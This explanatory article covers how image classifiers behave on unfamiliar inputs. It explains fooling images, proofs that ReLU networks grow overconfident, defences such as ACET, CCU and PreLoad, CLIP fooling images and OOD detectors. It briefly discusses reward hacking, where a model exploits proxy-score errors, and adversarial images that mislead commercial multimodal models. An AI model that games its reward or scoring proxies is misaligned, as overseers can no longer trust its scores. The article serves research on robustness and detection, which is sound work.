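# Classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs, and how proxy scores reward exploitative ones

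## What a classifier learns, and what changes when its score becomes a target

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, photographs into a thousand kinds of object, or molecules into active and inactive against a disease. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by training the network on labelled examples. The network returns a score along with each class. People also use this score to rank candidate drugs, pick the best of several generated images, and train other models to produce outputs that score higher.

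These uses have two problems. A classifier returns a score for any input of the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A process that selects for high scores also tends to end up with inputs whose scores are wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task better.

### How training sets the scores

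Suppose engineers want to tell cats from dogs. They collect photographs, label each one, and hold some back for testing. For every photograph the network outputs two raw numbers, one per class, known as logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that class $k$ with logit $z_k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

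If a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, it assigns cat a probability of 95%. The largest class probability, here 95%, is the classifier's confidence.

Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities fit the labels. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* first defines a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are across the training data, and then looks for parameters that make it small. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the photograph above, this loss is 0.05 if the animal is a cat and 3.05 if it is a dog, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

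Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of −20 and −23 also come out as 95% cat, so an image that matches neither class can get the same confidence as a good picture of a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential also grows fast, so small changes in the logits can move the probabilities a lot. They warned against reading the top probability directly as the chance of being right. Their classifier for handwritten digits erred on only 1.7% of test images, but its average confidence on those errors was 86%. Confidence still tended to be lower on errors than on correct answers, so it carries some information.

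If the cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, it still has to give "cat" and "dog" probabilities that add up to 1, because it has no output for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025), which gives this example, argues that the classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. If pointed outlines count towards "cat", because cats have pointed ears, then a tail fin might count too. The loss doesn't discourage this, because it is a sum over the training photographs and none of them shows an aeroplane. Two settings of the parameters that differ only in how they treat aeroplanes therefore have the same loss.

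Li and colleagues also trained a small network to distinguish images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because the three-way task had not required it to tell the two apart.

### Equal test scores, different classifiers

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit the counts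 equally well but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

In an image recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that determines choices such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

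Two copies chose different labels for 16% of the ordinary test images and for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The increase is partly due to low accuracy on ObjectNet, which was only 26%, since models that are usually wrong can differ in many ways. Low accuracy explains the spread under pixelation less easily. Copies of a larger network trained on far more data disagreed less often, on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet, so scale reduced the problem without removing it. The problem is still a concern in medical imaging, where *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates how much extra evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another, given the variation between seeds.

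Training data can also contain misleading cues. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Every well-trained copy would probably learn to rely on the ink. When the problem is underspecification, copies instead fail on different inputs, and comparing them can reveal problems that don't show up in a single copy's test score.

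### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input is the kind the classifier was trained on, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect OOD inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a car shown to an animal classifier.

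A covariate shift changes how things look but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A semantic shift introduces a class that the classifier has no label for, such as aeroplanes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) write $X$ for the input and $C$ for the label. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(C \mid X)$ stays the same. Under semantic shift, $P(C \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same. The two shifts seldom occur separately in real data. Aeroplanes, for example, change the pixels as well as the classes, and Wang and colleagues criticise standard large-scale tests for mixing the two shifts.

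The two cases call for different responses. A cat at night is still a cat, and the classifier should label it as one. Zhang and colleagues even count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is on the list of labels. The aeroplane has no correct label, so the best the classifier can do is flag it.

OOD inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they do not. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near and an aeroplane is far. Benchmarks define the two categories differently. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they group the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), used a different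 rule, under which near-OOD inputs have only a semantic shift and far-OOD inputs also have an obvious covariate shift. By that rule, an aeroplane photographed in the same style as the pets would arguably count as near.

### Natural, random and searched inputs

How an input reaches the classifier matters too. Some inputs occur naturally, such as holiday snapshots. Others are random, such as the images Hendrycks and Gimpel made for some of their tests by setting every pixel to an independent random value. The classifier's score plays no part in producing either kind.

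In a search, the score determines which inputs are kept. A simple search generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest cat probability. Another follows the network's gradient, which gives the pixel changes that raise the cat logit fastest. Such searches can produce fooling images, which a classifier labels with high confidence even though people cannot recognise them as anything. How an input was produced is separate from the kind of shift it represents. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists both ordinary changes of style and adversarial examples under covariate shift, although adversarial examples are made by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong.

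Test accuracy is an average over inputs from one distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from that same distribution. For natural inputs of the familiar kind, the contract is worth a good deal. It does not cover a search. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a quirk that sends the cat probability to its maximum whatever the picture shows. The quirk can cost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is about the standard deviation between seeds of ResNet-50. Now generate $n$ images and keep the highest scorer. The chance that at least one of them has the quirk is

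$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is 1% for 10 images, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. An error too rare to show up in the test result has become the usual outcome.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) likewise argues that, for language models, selection can make a rare scoring error common even if the optimiser has no representation of the flaw it exploits. How soon this happens depends on the error's original probability and on the search pressure, which is how hard the process pushes for high scores. Search pressure is greater, for example, when the process tries more candidates or when training moves the model further.

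A search with access to the network can target its weaknesses directly instead of finding them by chance. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with random, fixed first-layer weights. They designed one small shift against a particular trained model and added it to every input, which tripled that model's error. The same shift had little effect on a second model that had the same test error and differed only in its random weights. Each such model has its own weak direction, which can't be identified from test error. The analysis covers a toy model learning a linear rule, but D'Amour and colleagues argue, without proving it, that similar dynamics hold in modern networks.

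### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

A proxy score is a measurable substitute for the quality that is wanted. An inaccurate proxy can still be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors become a problem when they favour some candidates over others and the score is used to choose between them.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. Three of them, regressional, extremal and adversarial, are directly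 relevant to learned scores. The fourth, causal Goodhart, arises when an intervention breaks the causal link between measure and goal.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise in the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the true goal, so selecting for a high $M$ selects partly for $G$ and partly for lucky noise. If 1,000 candidates all have a quality of 50 points, and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the top score will average about 82. With 10 candidates it would average about 65, and with a million about 99, but the winner's quality would still be 50. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise would give 50 on average, which is why an independent second measurement that the search never sees or optimises is so useful.

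Equal quality is the extreme case. If quality also varies between candidates, with a standard deviation of 10, the top score among 1,000 averages about 96 and the winner's true quality about 73. A random pick would average 50, so selection has helped, but the score makes the gain look twice as large as it is. Someone who knows the spread of both quality and error can use Bayes' rule to discount the winning score, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form of the problem seems the easiest to beat.

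These calculations assume well-behaved noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often the score differs from the goal by a very large amount, which is the tail of the discrepancy. They describe a weak law, under which pushing the score too far is useless for the goal, and a strong law, under which it does harm. Long tails make Goodhart effects, including harmful ones, more likely.

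**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the relation between score and quality breaks down at extreme values. People may have learned the relation from too narrow a range, or it may change beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Typical outputs stay within the range where the relation holds, but hard optimisation pushes them outside it. For example, a higher cat logit may well go with a clearer cat among ordinary photographs, but those photographs provide no evidence about images whose cat logit is ten times higher than any of theirs, and a gradient search may reach such images. A reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to score a language model's answers, can fail in the same way when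 the language model is trained to get higher scores.

An exploitative input, one that scores high on the proxy but low on the quality it stands for, can lie close to familiar data, so distance from that data does not fully explain exploitation. Wahi observes that a proxy may have large errors near where the search began, and that a search may travel far in directions where the score stays accurate.

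**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another party with its own goals who knows which measure the selector will use. For example, if a classifier picks the winner of a cat photograph competition, entrants who find this out can run their own searches and submit whatever scores highest. The organisers may look at only 20 entries and believe they have applied very little search pressure, even though each entrant has already tried thousands of images. A second classifier would help only if its errors differ from those of the first and the entrants cannot optimise against it too.

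## Image classifiers that are certain about noise and abstract patterns

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran searches of this kind on two well-known image classifiers, hoping to get pictures that people would recognise. They report that they mostly got static and abstract patterns, many of which the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. The term "fooling images" comes from their paper.

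One classifier was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The other was LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. LeNet misread fewer than 1% of its test digits. AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 42.6% of its test photographs, an error rate close to the best available when AlexNet came out.

### Breeding images for a high score

The main search used an evolutionary algorithm that stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it randomly altered one of the stored images and ran the result through the network. If the network gave the new image a higher probability for any class than it had given that class's stored image, the new image replaced the stored one.

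Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of representing an image. In the direct encoding, an image was a list of pixel values that began as random noise, and each value mutated independently. In the other, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. CPPNs use functions such as sines and Gaussians, so one mutation can add symmetry or repetition across the whole picture. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown that CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures, which they bred by picking the ones they liked.

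Both encodings fooled LeNet quickly. Within 50 generations, the direct encoding had produced an image for every digit that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of them looked like a digit. The CPPN images had more structure but were no easier to recognize as digits. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

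AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. A third method, gradient ascent, started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and adjusted the pixels until the confidence for a chosen class reached 99.99%. Those images were mostly unrecognisable too.

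The low figure for static was probably due largely to the search method. *SPOOF* (2025) returns to changing pixels directly, using a greedy search that keeps a change only if the score improves. This simple method consistently produced nearly blank, high-confidence fooling images on several classifiers.

Once people know the label, they can often see which features of a CPPN image produced its score. The "starfish" combines a watery blue with a starfish's orange, the "baseball" is pale with red stitches, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Such features are enough to separate one class from the other 999, which is all the training loss requires. Many of the images also repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. They took this as a sign that the networks learn small and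 medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should be less confident when a picture has a dozen pairs of fox ears.

### A second network, and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one network, then showed them to another to see how far the two shared their errors. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting parameters agreed on the label for 64% of the fooling images, but both gave 99% confidence to only 6%. For two MNIST networks, the figures were 46% and 27%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, agreed on the label for only about a fifth of the images.

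These figures apply only when the search doesn't use the second network's scores. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues had the search maximise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Two of the three networks had very similar designs, so a more varied set might have been harder to fool.

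They also tried training a network to recognize fooling images. They added a "fooling images" class filled with evolved CPPN pictures, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search again. This failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

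On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. It used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class contains, and retraining without that imbalance did not prevent fooling. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder in the fooling class, because it had learned to detect the style of CPPN images whether or not they showed anything recognisable. This makes new CPPN fooling images harder to evolve, but gives little reason to expect protection from a search that generates images another way.

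### Confidence on plain noise

Some of this overconfidence appears without any search for images that fool the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on images whose pixels were drawn at random from a normal distribution, and 83% on images of uniform random pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 77% on the normally distributed noise.

Confidence depends heavily on the network and the noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a different MNIST network with a penalty on large parameters, and its confidence on blurred noise averaged only 46%. But when they let a search change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise confidence, the average rose to 100%, so testing on random noise alone would have missed most of the problem.

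### Why confidence can grow with distance

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of each label $y$ given an image $X$, by dividing the space of all possible images into one region per class. The training photographs fill only a small part of each region, so an image can lie deep inside the starfish region, far from any boundary, without being close to any photograph of a starfish. A model that also learned $p(X)$, the probability of the image itself, could discount such images, but the models of this type available in 2014 could not handle images as varied as ImageNet's.

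Hein and colleagues proved a version of this for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and in region $l$ the logits are

$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l,$$

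where the matrix $V^l$ has one row for each class. The theorem assumes that no $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a scale $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

and this confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. "Almost every" excludes only a set of inputs with zero volume. Hein and colleagues call the assumption very weak, since they can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

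The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. At the point $\alpha x$ in that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of the matrix. This is linear in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Except in the excluded cases, where the largest slopes tie, one class has a larger slope than all the others, so its lead grows without limit and its probability goes to 1.

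Suppose a two-class network has no biases (constant terms) and an input produces logits of 2 and 1. The gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. Multiplying every number in the input by ten raises the logits to 20 and 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, even though the scaled input contains no new evidence for the first class. Biases can delay this effect but can't prevent it. If they lower the first class's logit by 5 relative to the second's, the gap at scale $\alpha$ is $\alpha - 5$, and confidence reaches 99.995% at a scale of 15.

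A common way to reduce a network's overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence for the scaled input in the example drops back to 73%, but scaling the original input a hundredfold returns it to 99.995%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of this kind solves the problem and that the architecture has to change. They also prove that radial basis function networks, an older design, avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example's influence fades with distance, so an input far from all of them gets nearly equal probabilities for every class.

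The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. They tested image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On each of the four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got over 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise reach the maximum, so these images are valid but mostly saturated.

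The theorem also doesn't explain the 91% confidence on Gaussian noise, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's network used a smooth alternative to the ReLU, so it was not piecewise linear, and nobody had scaled the noise up. Some newer designs also fall outside the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. This gives limited protection, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 99.995% confidence.

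### Training on the worst noise nearby

Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence on noise. In their first, simple version, half of each training batch is ordinary labelled images and the other half is noise. The noise is made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. For these noise images, the loss penalises the largest class probability, which pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes.

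The full version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), adds a search. For each noise image $Z$, the training program takes 40 gradient steps to find the nearby image $u$ on which the network is most confident, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. It then trains on $u$ in place of $Z$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \leq 0.3} L_{\text{out}}(u)\Big],$$

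where $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is the usual loss averaged over the labelled images, $\mathbb{E}_Z$ is an average over noise images, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the logarithm of the largest class probability and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The method adapts adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that a search has made difficult, to images that belong to no class.

The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

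| Images shown | Ordinary training | Training on plain noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise stopped the network from being overconfident on such noise and made it much less confident on house numbers, but a search could still find images close to the training noise that the network classified with near certainty. ACET fixed most of this problem without hurting accuracy. Its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training.

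ACET requires more computation, mainly because it takes 40 gradient steps for every batch. It also made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images. It offers no guarantee, because ACET networks are still ReLU networks and the theorem applies to them. Scaled-up noise still reached 99.9% confidence, although for CIFAR-10 the median scaling factor required was 45, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. A classifier of house numbers was still overconfident on half of the scaled images after their pixels were returned to the valid range.

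### A guarantee from densities

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) modelled the missing $p(X)$, the probability of an image. The more powerful models of $p(X)$ had the same weakness as classifiers and could rate images far from their training data as highly probable. Meinke and Hein therefore used Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves. These are crude models of images, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to work out.

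Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), fits one mixture to the training images and another to a broad collection of other images. Call the two densities $p(x \mid i)$ and $p(x \mid o)$, for "in" and "out". For $M$ classes, the reported probability of class $y$ is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x, i)\,\hat p(x \mid i) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,\hat p(x \mid o)}{\hat p(x \mid i) + \lambda\,\hat p(x \mid o)},$$

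where $\hat p(y \mid x, i)$ is the ordinary softmax output and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of "out" to "in" inputs, which they set to 1. The formula is a weighted average of the network's answer and an even split between the classes. Suppose a ten-class network is 100% confident about an image. If the "in" density is 100 times the "out" density, the reported confidence is 99.1%. If the ratio is the other way round, it is 10.9%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the method tempers the confidence without changing the chosen label.

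During training, Meinke and Hein keep every Gaussian in the "out" mixture at least twice as wide as any in the "in" mixture. The "in" density therefore falls faster with distance, and they prove that confidence tends to $1/M$ far from the training data, even if the underlying network uses ReLUs. A second result bounds confidence for every image in a ball around a given point, so no search inside the ball can exceed that bound.

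They tested this on balls around 200 images of uniform noise, choosing each ball so that CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times that of an even split across classes. They ran a strong search inside the balls against ten methods, counting an attack as successful if it found an image on which the classifier's confidence was higher than its median on real test images. The search never succeeded against CCU, as the proof requires. It always or almost always succeeded against most of the other methods, including some that had done well on the same noise without a search. ACET was the exception, with success rates between 0% and 3.5%.

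CCU raised test error from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, but only from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10. It also needs the two density models and a large collection of images to represent everything outside the training distribution. Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available. The guarantee depends on the Gaussian mixtures. If an image gets a high "in" density, CCU leaves the network's confidence unchanged, and the experiment only used balls centered on noise images.

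### An extra logit that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues wanted a guarantee without density models. Their method, PreLoad, adds one class for unfamiliar inputs, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done, but computes its logit differently. A network turns an image $x$ into a list of internal features $G(x)$, and an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of these. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares,

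$$z_{k+1}(x) = w_{k+1}^\top G(x)^2 + b_{k+1},$$

with every weight in $w_{k+1}$ positive. When the features grow in proportion to the distance, the ordinary logits grow in proportion too, while the extra one grows with the square.

Suppose the two features in the earlier example are 2 and 1 and serve directly as the ordinary logits. An extra class with weights of 0.1 and a bias of −3 then has a logit of $0.1 \times (4 + 1) - 3 = -2.5$, so it gets a probability of 0.8% and the first class keeps 72.5%. Scaling the input tenfold raises the ordinary logits to 20 and 10 but the extra logit to 47, so practically all the probability goes to the extra class. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every input to a ReLU network, under the same condition on identical rows.

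In the PreLoad experiments, the extra class was trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images, and the networks were tested on noise multiplied by 10,000. Each detector's threshold was set so that it accepted 95% of real test images. At that threshold, standard networks accepted between 99% and 100% of the noise, and PreLoad accepted none. Networks with an ordinary logit for the extra class accepted anything from none to all of it, depending on the dataset and the training run.

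These test inputs are far outside the range of any real image. On realistic unfamiliar images, the ordinary extra class did about as well as PreLoad. For CIFAR-10, the extra class wrongly accepted 5.7% of these images and PreLoad 6.0%, compared with 51.1% for a standard network. Most of the benefit on real images therefore seems to come from the 300,000 training examples, and the squared term mainly adds protection at extreme distances.

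Training with PreLoad from scratch lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.9% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10. Adding it to a trained network and training for a few more rounds lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy only to 76.8%, but that version accepted more unfamiliar images as familiar. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work, so the proof is not evidence that PreLoad would withstand a search among valid images like the one from 2014.

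### One image for many captions

Many image systems no longer have a fixed list of classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) turns an image and a caption each into a vector, or list of numbers, and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine can't exceed 1, however long the vectors are, so the score can't grow without limit as it does in the ReLU theorem, but fooling images still exist.

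Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that CLIP matches to many captions at once. Each step of the search raised the score of whichever caption matched worst. The first targets were the titles and painters of ten famous artworks. The real paintings scored about 0.3 on their own titles. One image, found by following the gradient from random pixels, scored at least 0.54 on all ten. A second search started from an ordinary picture, stayed fairly close to it and reached 0.45 or more. A third used only CLIP's scores, not its parameters, and reached between 0.32 and 0.38.

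The same approach worked on ImageNet. A single image optimized for 25 class names outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, probably because many of the names are related in meaning. If someone added such an image to a searchable photo collection, it would probably come first for a wide range of queries.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the modality gap. CLIP places images and captions in separate parts of its space, so even a photograph that fits its caption perfectly scores only about 0.3. This leaves room for a search to find images that score higher than natural ones. To test this explanation, they shifted the two groups towards each other. The image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs then beat only 3.2%. But when they ran the search again on the altered model, the new image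 beat 63.2%, so the shift weakened the attack but did not stop it. They also trained a separate network to recognise images from one of their three searches, with 99.01% accuracy. As with the retrained AlexNet, that accuracy applies to the kind of image the detector was trained on. Two newer models of the same family, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, pushed the scores higher while trying to preserve image quality. Their search maximises the average match across the captions and penalises uneven scores and pixel values outside a set range. They report average score gains of 42.7% on the artwork captions and 27.3% on ImageNet classes. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, they reached an average score of about 0.66 on the ten artworks while keeping the image nearly as clear as the original.

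The fooling images' high scores depend on colour. Converting these images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, while ordinary images lost only 8.5%. Chen and colleagues turned this into a test that flags an image if its score drops by more than both a set amount and a set fraction. The test was right 91% of the time on altered and unaltered pictures from 25 ImageNet classes. They had adjusted the two thresholds after looking at how the scores were distributed, so the test may be less accurate on new images. They argue that an attacker would struggle to keep the greyscale score up without losing much of the gain, but concede that the test may not work against other attacks, particularly ones that raise the score only slightly.

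CLIP's weaknesses also affect the large commercial models that answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used only public CLIP models to make subtle changes to ordinary images. The altered images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Attacks that disguised a person's identity or hid explicit content succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models. These images are adversarial examples rather than noise or abstract patterns, since people still see a normal picture. They show that an attacker doesn't need access to the model under attack.

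*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes an effect that researchers call a mirage, in which a question-answering model gives a confident and often correct answer about an image it was never given. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) raises the same doubt about POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is present in an image. Deleting 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of visual information that reach the language part of the model, lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the remaining quarter may have been enough to find the object, because the vision part of such a model can spread information from the whole image across its tokens before any are deleted.

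## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and the benchmarks that rank them

An OOD detector adds a "none of these" option to a trained classifier. It scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold go to the classifier as usual, and the detector flags the rest, for example so that a person can review them. Engineers usually set the threshold using only familiar data, often so that 95% of held-out familiar images pass. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

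### Three ways to score familiarity

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it now goes by the name of maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

The baseline can work even for networks that are confident about noise, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. With Hendrycks and Gimpel's overconfident digit classifier, a real digit still outscored an image of Gaussian noise about 90% of the time. The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, a word from a newspaper outscored a word from a blog only 61% of the time.

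Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the raw logits $z_k$. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and the detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. For the cat-and-dog classifier, logits of 4 and 1 gave the same confidence as −20 and −23, but the negative energies are 4.05 and −19.95. Softmax discards the overall height of the logits, and energy keeps it. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

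In one of the paper's examples, a classifier was 100% confident about a familiar photograph and 99% confident about a house number it had never been trained to recognise. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Energy is still vulnerable to the ReLU problem. In the earlier example, scaling up an input raised its logits from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10. This raises its negative energy from 2.3 to 20, so the distant input looks more familiar than the original.

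A third family of scores uses the network's internal features, usually those just before the logits. If $h(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ its average for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features around those averages, the Mahalanobis score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis score of an input is the negative of its squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to its usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 10 adds 100 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 1 in the second. Chemists use similar distances to define a model's applicability domain, the range of molecules on which they trust it.

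### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

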